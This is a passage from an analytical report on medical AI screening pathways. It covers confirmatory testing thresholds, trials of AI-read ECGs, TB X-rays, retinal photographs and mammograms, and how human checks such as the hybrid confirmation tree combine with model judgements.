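With a confirmatory test in place, the threshold decides who takes the test. Let *p* be the probability that a person with a given score has the disease, *M* the harm of missing a case, *T* the harm and cost of one test, and *s* the test's sensitivity. Leaving aside the few healthy people who get a wrong confirmation, a test is worth giving if

$$p \times s \times M > T,\quad\text{so}\quad p > \frac{T}{s\,M}$$

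If missing one case is as bad as running 50 tests, and the test finds 95% of cases, the best threshold is the score where *p* is about 2.1%.

A person who only just reaches the threshold usually has a far lower risk than the average for everyone flagged. In Tondo, 15.8% of the people who took the sputum test were positive, compared with 1.7% of those whom the last rise in the threshold would have excluded. That 1.7% is about one positive in 59 tests, so someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 50 tests would have raised the threshold, as the team did, but someone who thinks it is as bad as 60 would not.

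The next table gives the opaque model three possible thresholds, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tests | Sick people confirmed | Healthy people wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 98% | 278 | 76.0 | 4.0 |
| Middle | 92% | 95% | 587 | 87.4 | 9.9 |
| Low | 97% | 85% | 1,582 | 92.2 | 29.7 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one takes 309 more tests and finds 11.4 more cases, or one for every 27 tests. Moving from there to the low threshold takes about 209 more tests for each extra case, and about 20 more healthy people get a wrong diagnosis. If one missed case counts as much as 50 tests, the middle threshold is the best of the three.

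If the laboratory can run only 400 tests, the programme cannot use the middle threshold. It has to raise the threshold until the laboratory can test everyone flagged, and it then misses cases that would have taken only 27 tests each to find. The designer can use this calculation to show how much disease is missed because of the shortage of tests, which is a better argument for a bigger laboratory budget than the model's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) likewise treats threshold calibration and the capacity for confirmatory tests as part of the value of X-ray software.

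A single threshold may also be wrong for some groups. Older people in Uganda had a surplus of abnormal X-ray scores, so the same score probably meant a lower risk in an older person. The rule above would then set a higher threshold for older people. Sung and colleagues examined separate thresholds by age and sex for this kind of reason.

### From electrocardiogram to ultrasound

The heart can pump weakly for years before a person notices any symptoms. Doctors assess how well it pumps by the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Measuring this requires an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), but opaque models can estimate the risk of a low ejection fraction from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. An ordinary ECG costs $50 and an echocardiogram $1,801, according to *Cost-Effectiveness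 of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), so it makes sense to use the ECG to decide who gets an echocardiogram.

The EAGLE trial tested this in American primary care. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports that researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams to receive the model's results or to carry on as usual. The 22,641 patients had no history of heart failure and were having an ECG anyway. The model scored patients in both groups and flagged 6%. In the group that received results, a flag led to an email suggesting an echocardiogram. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that more emails followed if the doctor neither ordered one nor gave a reason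 for refusing.

Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in that group and 1.6% in the other. Overall, only slightly more patients in that group had an echocardiogram (19.2% against 18.2%), a difference that chance could explain. Among flagged patients, 49.6% had the scan, against 38.1% in the other group.

Even after the emails, half the flagged patients had no confirmatory test. Thao and colleagues give the counts using a stricter limit, an ejection fraction of 40% or less. In the group that received results, the model flagged 692 people. Of these, 343 had a scan, which confirmed 78 cases. Doctors also scanned 1,879 people whom the model had cleared, and found 24 more. Almost a quarter of the 102 confirmed cases came from outside the flagged group, because doctors kept ordering scans on their own judgement. If doctors stopped scanning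 patients because the model had cleared them, they would miss those cases. Another 9,002 people whom the model cleared had no scan, so the trial can't show how many cases the model missed.

Tsai and colleagues ran a similar trial with 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital, none of them under a heart specialist. New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5%. Here the alerts did not lead to more scans. Doctors who received alerts scanned 231 of 629 flagged patients and found 79 with a low ejection fraction, while doctors without alerts scanned 248 of 583 and found 50. The alerts seem to have helped doctors pick the right patients to scan, perhaps because they asked heart specialists for advice more often (29.3% of flagged patients against 23.5%).

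The researchers in Taiwan had chosen a threshold that balanced sensitivity against specificity. In earlier testing it gave a sensitivity of 72.4% and a specificity of 89.1%. There is no general reason to balance the two, and missing more than a quarter of cases is hard to justify if the next step is a harmless scan and the hospital has spare scanning capacity.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined these two trials with a smaller one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. They estimated that the models raised new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra diagnosis for about every 204 people screened. They rate the evidence for this as high-certainty in the text but low-certainty in a table. The lower rating is more convincing, because doctors knew which patients had alerts, and the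 Nigerian trial gave everyone in the model group an echocardiogram and also used a digital stethoscope.

Ahmed and colleagues also report predictive values of 34.2% in Taiwan and about 19.5% in EAGLE, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first is a share of the flagged people who had a scan. The second is a share of all flagged people, half of whom had no scan, which makes the American model look much worse. If all of EAGLE's diagnoses came from those scans, its predictive value would be about 39% when calculated the Taiwanese way. Comparing two pathways therefore requires checking which people the percentages leave out.

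To measure more directly what a model misses, researchers must scan people it has cleared. UT Southwestern's *AI-powered electrocardiogram detects early signs of heart failure* (2026) describes a study of nearly 6,000 patients in Kenya, of whom 1,444 had echocardiograms, including some the model had cleared. Among those 1,444, the model's sensitivity was 95.6% and its specificity 79.4%. The published figures imply that about 14% of those scanned, and about 43% of those the model flagged, had a weak left ventricle. The model's supplier contributed to the study, and one of the study's lead authors has consulted for or received fees from companies involved, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

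The scan also has to come soon after the flag. Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, criticise a study that accepted echocardiograms up to a year after the ECG. Three-quarters of its patients had theirs within about 15 days, but a scan many months later may show disease that has developed since, or the effects of treatment. In that case, it neither confirms nor refutes the flag.

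A confirmatory test makes the diagnosis reliable, but it doesn't establish that early diagnosis helps, and nobody has yet shown that these pathways make patients live longer. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to test this, and deaths in the Taiwanese trial were about equal in the two groups. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* advises against widespread use until results are available from larger trials with longer follow-up. Thao and colleagues calculate a gain of 0.014 years of healthy life per person screened, or about five days, but their simulation assumes that everyone with a diagnosis gets effective treatment.

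A pathway also fails if doctors don't use its first step. A British trial gave general practices a stethoscope with AI models to detect heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases* reports that practices with the device detected heart failure at about the same rate as those without it, and that many used it less over time. Detection was higher among patients examined with the device, but doctors may have chosen patients they were already worried about, so this doesn't show that the device improved detection.

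### From chest X-ray to sputum test

In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) first endorsed X-ray software as a replacement for human readers. WHO describes the recommendation as conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and kept it in its later guidelines (WHO, 2025). The original evidence came from three evaluations in different populations. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that methodological problems prevented WHO from combining the results, so it could only give ranges for the software and for human readers. The software has changed since then. WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to its announcement, reprinted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

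Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, tested a recent version of CAD4TB, the software that the Tondo project used. Their sample was 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without it, drawn from five South African studies that had looked for cases in the community. The reference standard was Xpert Ultra (a more sensitive version of Xpert), a sputum culture, or both. At a threshold score of 5 out of 100, the software's sensitivity was 90% and its specificity was only 44.9%. At a threshold of 10, sensitivity was 85% and specificity was 54.1%. WHO's target at the time was a sensitivity above 90% with a specificity above 70%.

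Even these figures may be too favorable. Two of the five studies collected sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so they would have missed anyone with tuberculosis who had neither.

Software that sends about half of all healthy people for a sputum test can still be useful, because the test removes most of those false alarms. The main drawback is the extra laboratory work, and the amount depends on how common the disease is. If 2.6% of people have tuberculosis, as in the group from which Scott and colleagues drew their cases, lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 requires about 70 more tests for each extra case flagged. If 1% have it, the figure is about 183. If two districts with these rates both judged a missed case to be as bad as 100 tests, the first would be right to lower the threshold to 5 and the second to keep it at 10.

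Scott and colleagues also compared giving Xpert Ultra to everyone with giving it only to people the software flagged. Testing only flagged people cut the cost of each case found and treated by 20% to 53%, from $4,698 to between $2,207 and $3,745. But the programme also missed more people with tuberculosis, as its diagnostic yield (roughly the share of cases it finds) fell from 65% to between 40% and 59%.

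Some of those people have X-rays that look normal. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* found that, on average across 17 national surveys, 83% of people with confirmed tuberculosis had an abnormal chest X-ray. If only the X-ray decides who gives sputum, the other 17% are likely to go home untested. The share varies a lot between countries, and in Lesotho and Namibia almost everyone with confirmed disease had an abnormal X-ray. Scott and colleagues found that the software did worse in people with HIV, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.85 in people without it. Where HIV is common, a programme might do better to take sputum from everyone with HIV, whatever their X-ray score.

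The sputum test also misses some people with the disease, and the X-ray score can help find them. With the invented test above, an average flagged person who tests negative still has a 0.9% chance of disease. But for someone whose score puts the risk at 60%, a negative result only lowers it to about 7%. Datta, Story and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection thresholds can guide repeat rapid molecular testing in TB screening*, suggest using the score to choose who gets a second molecular test, since repeating it for everyone would cost a lot. But the second test may miss the same people as the first, so the gain is likely to be smaller than it would be if the two tests' errors were independent.

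*Accuracy of computer-aided detection of chest x-rays for pulmonary tuberculosis* investigated whether an X-ray score could help doctors interpret "trace" results from Xpert, which are weak positives. The patients had come to clinics on their own initiative, so the score was new information. In a screening programme it usually isn't, because the score is the reason the person gave sputum. A doctor who treats it as further support for a trace result is counting much of the same evidence twice. A culture would be better, although it takes weeks.

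### From retinal photograph to eye examination

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina, and software can now decide immediately whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. The specialist can widen the pupil and examine parts of the retina that the photograph doesn't show, so the examination can provide new evidence.

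*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises the main trial of LumineticsCore, the first such system authorised in the United States to work without a doctor interpreting the image. In 900 patients, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it could grade 96.1% of cases. The safe rule for a programme is to treat the remaining, ungradable photographs as positive results.

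Getting flagged people to a specialist is the harder problem. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* describes the ACCESS trial, in which researchers offered one group of 8- to 21-year-olds with diabetes an automated eye check during a clinic visit and gave another group a referral and some education. All 81 people offered the check had it, but only 22% of the 83 given a referral had an eye examination within six months. The software found something abnormal in 25 people. Of these, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye-care provider, and nobody confirmed or ruled out the finding in the other 9.

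People seem more likely to attend a follow-up appointment if they get their screening result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda in which software flagged 275 of 827 people. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% attended their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait for a human grader. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and estimated that attendance was 1.89 times as high with AI-assisted screening. The results varied greatly between studies, and the review credits the redesign of the whole pathway as well as the software. Several programmes had also added other measures to encourage people to attend.

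Attendance can matter more than the choice of model. In the invented programme, if only 64% of flagged people take the confirmatory test, the opaque model leads to 56 confirmed cases instead of 87. In Tondo, where people gave sputum on the spot, 98% of those flagged had the test. At that rate, even the interpretable model would lead to 78 confirmed cases. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a better model or same-day testing should do this calculation first.

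*Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* sets out the plan for a trial that counts the people who really have eye disease needing referral and who attend the clinic within eight weeks. Flagging healthy people doesn't improve the result on this measure, nor does correctly flagging people who then don't attend.

### Decisions that no test can confirm in time

Sepsis can kill within hours, but a blood culture usually takes at least a day to show anything, and a negative culture doesn't rule sepsis out. After an alert, a doctor can quickly examine the patient and measure lactate, which adds some evidence but doesn't settle the question. Most patients the newer Epic model flagged did not have sepsis, so the doctor has to decide about antibiotics without knowing whether this patient does.

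A confirmatory test cannot check a forecast, because the predicted outcome has not happened yet. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions DeepDR Plus, a model that predicts from one photograph how a patient's diabetic eye disease will progress over five years. An examination today shows only the present state of the eye. If the clinic monitors a high-risk patient more closely and treats them earlier, the damage may never appear, and nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the treatment worked. Courts have the same difficulty with predictions of re-arrest, because a judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers can still validate such a model on people whose care or release did not depend on it.

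When a model recommends a treatment, a test can check the facts that went into the recommendation, such as the gene variant in the breast-cancer example. But no test can show how the same patient would have done with a different treatment. The same problem arises in allocating donated livers.

The definitive test for some diagnoses can injure the patient. A biopsy deep in the body, for example, may cause bleeding or infection. If a miss is only five times as bad as the biopsy, the threshold rule requires a risk of at least 21% before anyone has one. The average person whom the opaque model flags has a risk of 15.7%, so sending all of them for a biopsy would do more harm than good. The programme could first give them a harmless scan. If the scan were positive in 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones, and its errors were independent of the model's, those with a positive scan would have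 a risk of about 46%, and a biopsy would be reasonable.

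## Adding an independent second human judgement

When no test can confirm a result in time, as with a sepsis alert, a person's judgement may be the only check. Even where a test exists, a radiologist who reads every scan may find patients the model missed.

In the usual arrangement, called the advisory set-up, the radiologist sees the model's answer before judging the case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare this with a method they call the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and the model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case and settles it. At least one person therefore agrees with every final answer, and nobody has to decide whether to trust the model.

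### The two accuracy formulas

Let *h* be the share of cases a person gets right and *a* the share the model gets right. Suppose that everyone is equally accurate and that errors are independent, so people are no more likely to be wrong about the cases that the model gets wrong. Then

$$\text{accuracy of the tree} = ha + h(1-a)h + (1-h)ah$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. In the second term, the model is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. In the third term, the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the model.

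If people are right 80% of the time and the model 90%, the terms are 72%, 6.4% and 14.4%, which add up to 92.8%. The first person and the model disagree in 26% of cases, so 100 cases take 126 human judgements.

The accuracy of the advisory set-up depends on what people do when the model contradicts them. Let *c* be the share of correct opposing advice that they accept, and *w* the share of wrong opposing advice that they accept. If people never change an answer that the model agrees with, then

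$$\text{accuracy with advice} = ha + h(1-a)(1-w) + (1-h)ac$$

Across their datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people accepted 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong opposing advice. At those rates, the same people and model would be right about 84.5% of the time (72% + 6.4% + 6.1%). This is better than a person alone but worse than accepting all of the model's advice, which would be right 90% of the time. To match the tree while rejecting 80% of wrong advice, people would have to accept 80% of correct opposing advice instead of 34%.

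In this example, the whole gap comes from cases where the first person is wrong and the model is right. A person who has already reached an answer tends to keep it, but the second person in the tree has not yet reached one.

The tree works like a vote of three in which the model takes one person's place. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, compares the tree with a vote among three people, where the third votes only if the first two disagree. With people who are 80% accurate, that vote is right 89.6% of the time and takes 232 judgements per 100 cases.

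The final decision is a majority vote of the two people and the model, so the order of the people doesn't affect accuracy if errors are independent. If an expert is right 95% of the time, a colleague 80% and the model 90%, the final decision is right 96.7% of the time in either order. But an expert who goes first has to judge every case, while one who goes second judges only the 26% of cases where the colleague and the model disagree.

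### When a human check lowers accuracy

A human check can also make a good model's results worse. The derivation below is new, but it starts from Berger and colleagues' formula and assumes independent errors.

The tree's final answer differs from the model's only when both people reject the model's answer. This corrects an error if the model is wrong and both people are right, which happens in a share *h*²(1 − *a*) of cases. It creates an error if the model is right and both people are wrong, which happens in a share (1 − *h*)²*a*. The tree is therefore more accurate than the model alone if

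$$h^2(1-a) > (1-h)^2a,\quad\text{so}\quad a < \frac{h^2}{h^2+(1-h)^2}$$

| Accuracy of each person | The tree beats the model alone if the model's accuracy is below | Accuracy of the tree with a 90% model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 79.2% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 86.8% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 92.8% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

If people are right 60% of the time, the tree would correct 3.6 of the model's errors in every 100 cases and create 14.4 new ones. A hospital that adds a weak human check to a strong model for reassurance may be harming patients. It should measure how accurate its staff are without the model before deciding whether to add a human check.

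In screening, overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because a programme that cleared everyone would be right 99% of the time if 1% had the disease. The same formula works for sensitivity and specificity separately. Suppose radiologists in the invented programme have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. With the opaque model, the tree would find 93.4 of the 100 sick people, compared with 92 for the model alone. It would correct about 5 of the model's 8 misses, but the two radiologists would together overrule about 4 of its 92 correct flags. False alarms would fall from 495 to about 72, so about 165 people would need the confirmatory test instead of 587. The first radiologist would read all 10,000 scans and the second about 965.

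The designer can also adjust the balance by moving the model's threshold. If the model flagged every scan, one radiologist's flag would be enough for a positive result, whereas if it flagged none, both radiologists would have to flag the scan. Thresholds in between allow a range of compromises that a fixed vote among people does not.

### Results from ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In each dataset, some judgements came from people working alone and others from people who had the model's advice. The researchers simulated the tree by pairing people who had worked alone. The tree was more accurate than the advisory set-up in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The estimates below come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from these raw gains.

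| Task | Who judged | Gain from the tree, in points (95% interval) | Cases that needed a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, first dataset | Dermatologists | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Skin cancer, second dataset | Dermatologists | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Growths seen in colonoscopy | Experts | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Growths seen in colonoscopy | Less experienced doctors | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
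| Re-arrest | Lay people | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Faked videos | Lay people | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| False news headlines | Lay people | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Lay people | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Lay people | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | Lay people | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

In four of the ten datasets, including two of the four medical ones, the interval includes zero, so chance could explain the gain. The pooled estimate is 4.45 points, but the re-arrest data, which make up 1,983 of the 3,220 cases, probably raised it. A hospital should therefore expect a gain closer to those in the medical datasets.

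In six of the datasets, people judged each case alone before they saw the advice. Asking doctors to commit to a judgement first is therefore not enough to get the benefit of the tree. The advice can't influence that first judgement, but the same doctor then decides whether to abandon it.

The tree's advantage over advice depended heavily on the second person's accuracy. Berger and colleagues sorted people into three groups by how accurate they were without help. When the second person came from the best group, the tree beat advice by 5.6 points for the strongest first judges and by 17 points for the weakest. When the second person came from the weakest group, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice.

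Four of the datasets also had versions in which people saw some kind of explanation, giving 16 further comparisons. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in 2 and less accurate in 3. The 11 gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because in three of them, including the largest, people saw highlighted words, a heatmap or example reviews but not the model's answer. Of the other eight, only the result for dermatologists has an interval that excludes zero.

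All three losses were on hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time and the model 87%. By the condition above, people this close to guessing should not check a model that is more than about 52% accurate. The tree's largest loss, 6 points, was to people who saw the model's answer along with a statement of the model's accuracy.

The tree also takes more labour than the advisory set-up, since 20% to 49% of cases needed a second person. A hospital could add the same extra time to the advisory set-up, for example by giving a second doctor the cases where the first rejects the advice. The tree's advantage over that arrangement could be smaller.

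Nobody in these datasets worked as part of a tree. In practice, a second doctor would know that a colleague and the software had disagreed, and might be more careful as a result or try to guess which answer came from the software. A hospital that tries the tree should hide both earlier answers from the second doctor. It could also mix in some cases where the first doctor and the software agreed, so that the second doctor doesn't know which cases are disputed.

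### Errors that people and models share

On average, the model was right in 77 of every 100 cases. Berger and colleagues' pooled rates imply that the first person disagreed with the model in about 13 of the 23 cases it got wrong and made the same mistake in the other 10. The tree accepts those 10 wrong answers without a second human judgement.

| In every 100 cases | Tree | Advisory set-up |
|---|---|---|
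| Model errors that people corrected | 6 | 10 |
| Correct model answers that people overruled | 6 | 14 |

People corrected more of the model's errors in the advisory set-up than in the tree. When the model contradicted a person who was right, that person rejected the advice 80% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree rejected the model's answer only 47% of the time. The tree was still more accurate overall because people in the advisory set-up overruled so many of the model's correct answers. The difference in error correction matters for a hospital that wants people mainly as a safeguard against an occasional serious fault in the model.

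If errors were independent, the second person would have been right in those disputes roughly 69% of the time, about as often as people usually were. The actual figure of 47% suggests that cases that mislead the model tend to mislead people too. Replacing the independence assumption in the worked example with the measured rates (the second person sides with a correct model 71% of the time) lowers the tree's accuracy from 92.8% to about 88.5%. That is still better than advice, but worse than the model alone.

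The companion paper found the same thing with real data. In six datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, re-arrest and political forecasts, the tree beat the vote among three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the model alone in all six, even for re-arrest, where the model was only slightly better than people. Berger and colleagues also calculated what happens when people's answers closely match both each other's and the model's. They found no combination of accuracies at which the tree would beat both the model and the vote.

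The condition for beating the model should therefore be treated as a best case. Adding this check very likely makes results worse when a model fails the condition, and may do so even when the model passes.

Hospitals can use a silent run to measure how often radiologists and the model miss the same people. For example, suppose that among 100 people with the disease, radiologists miss 20 and the model misses 8. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1.6 people on average. If the hospital finds that both miss the same 6 people, a second radiologist can correct few of the model's errors, and the money would probably be better spent on a different kind of test.

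### Breast screening in Sweden

Many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram separately. Trials of AI in breast screening therefore show what happens when software is added to, or partly replaces, an independent second human judgement.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI within a mammography screening programme, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI. The software gave each mammogram in the first group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. About 90% of mammograms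 went to a single reader, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The radiologists also had the software's help in detecting cancers, so they did not judge independently of it.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise this rate by more than 20%, and it did so, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, since that interval includes no difference and chance could easily explain a difference of 12%.

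Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that 29% more cancers were detected in the AI group, with 44% less reading for radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here appears to be the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If so, it would also rise if screening found more cancers that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond 2 cm or spread to nearby tissue (38 against 48), though the researchers present these counts only as descriptions.

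MASAI is good evidence that a programme with two readers can safely use this software to send most mammograms to just one reader. It can't show whether independence helps, because the AI group differed from the control group both in how many people read each mammogram and in what those people saw.

### Breast screening in Germany

PRAIM was larger but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women at 12 German sites, 461,818 of whom were included in the analysis. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a group that included both of them discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The radiologists could choose to read each mammogram in a viewer with or without AI. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for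 whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

The software marked about 57% of all mammograms as normal, and those readers could see the mark in the worklist before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist then judged such a mammogram to be clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The normal mark was ordinary advice. The alert came after an unaided judgement, but the same radiologist decided whether to change it.

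| Per 1,000 women, after adjustment | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Cancers confined to the milk ducts | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Detection rose by 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Of the women recalled with AI, 17.9% had cancer, compared with 14.9% of those recalled without it. But more than half of the extra cancers were confined to the milk ducts, and some of those might never have become dangerous. Chance could explain the increase in invasive cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether interval cancers become less common.

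The alert appeared for 2,233 mammograms that radiologists had judged clear. They changed their minds about 1,077 of these, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many cancers there were among the 1,156 mammograms for which they rejected the alert. A different radiologist, judging those mammograms without seeing the alert, might have found some of these cancers.

The mark may also have influenced readers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms marked normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. These counts are small and unadjusted, but they are what one would expect if readers looked less carefully at mammograms the software had marked normal. The median reading time for those mammograms was 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a mark nor an alert.

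Radiologists could choose which viewer to use, and this caused a serious problem for the study. Some used the AI viewer for mammograms marked normal and then switched to the other viewer for the rest, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. They gave most weight to the kinds of mammogram that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before this adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), but afterwards it was slightly lower. The researchers' checks supported the adjustment, but some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software, and a randomised trial would be more convincing.

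ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing independence. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and a high AI score sent the case to a group discussion even if neither had flagged it. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare different combinations. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. This suggests that software can replace one of two independent readings, but the study had no group of radiologists who saw the software's advice.

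*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a similar replacement with Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms. In a simulation, using the software as the second reader increased detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. The team then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed resetting.

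A trial to isolate the effect of independence would randomly assign mammograms to readers who see the software's output or to readers who don't. The software, the number of readers and the way of settling disagreements would be the same for both groups.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

The first reader does the most work in the tree because they have to judge every case. A programme can save much of that work by accepting the model's confident answers and sending people only the other cases. CoDoC, which Google researchers presented in 2023, was an early system of this kind for medical images. It learned from past cases which model scores had been more reliable than doctors' judgements, and left cases with other scores to the doctors. Eisemann and colleagues cite an earlier study by Leibig and colleagues, in which software classified the clearly normal and clearly suspicious mammograms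 and radiologists classified the others. On past data, this gave better results than either alone.

The condition for the tree to beat the model can be used to choose which cases to send for a human check. Suppose the 90% model is confident about 60% of cases, and gets 98% of those right but only 78% of the rest. If people get 80% of cases right in both groups, a human check helps only where the model's accuracy is below 94.1%, so only the uncertain cases should be sent.

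The last column shows the results if people also find the uncertain cases harder and get only 70% of them right, while their overall accuracy stays at 80%. All the figures assume that errors are independent among cases of the same kind.

| Arrangement | Human judgements per 100 cases | Accuracy | Accuracy if people find the same cases hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| One person decides the uncertain cases | 40 | 90.8% | 86.8% |
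| Tree for every case | 124 to 126 | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Tree for the uncertain cases only | 53 to 56 | 94.4% | 91.5% |

Handing uncertain cases to one person can do more harm than good. Involving someone because the model is uncertain makes sense only if that person does better than the model on those cases, or if the programme combines both answers. Using the tree only for uncertain cases gives the best results in both columns and takes less than half the human work of using it for every case.

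These results depend heavily on the model's confidence being justified. If its confident answers were right only 90% of the time, checking only the uncertain cases would give 89.6% in the first accuracy column, while using the tree for every case would give 91.3%.

Chatbots that read medical images are not yet good at recognising their own errors. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. For each of 200 radiology cases, 16 models had to either give a diagnosis and rate their confidence from 0 to 4, or answer that they did not know. A correct answer at high confidence earned full points, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. A high-confidence answer therefore raised a model's expected score only if it was more likely to be right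 than wrong.

Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising when to hand a case to a person. The most accurate model was therefore not the best choice for a programme that relies on confidence. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often, and models built for medicine were among the worst at this. The models were general or medical chatbots, not screening software with a tested threshold, so the results are weak evidence about products like the one in PRAIM.

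A model's accuracy also doesn't determine how much of its output people have to inspect. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured this for language models on six kinds of document work in finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund. Reviewers would start with the least confident answers and stop once they could expect no more than 1% of all answers to still be wrong. Ahuja used half the cases to set the stopping point and the other half to test it.

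| What the model had to do | Accuracy | Share of output people had to inspect | Tests in which errors stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Also cite sources and state its confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also check its own answers | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The most accurate version needed the most checking, because reviewers could not tell which of its answers were doubtful. Even weak confidence ratings, with an AUC of about 0.63 to 0.65 (0.5 is guessing), roughly halved the checking. But in 3 or 4 of the 20 tests, too many errors remained among the answers that nobody would have checked. The study is a small preprint by a single researcher, and most of its documents were artificial and tidier than real ones, so a real firm would probably have to check more.

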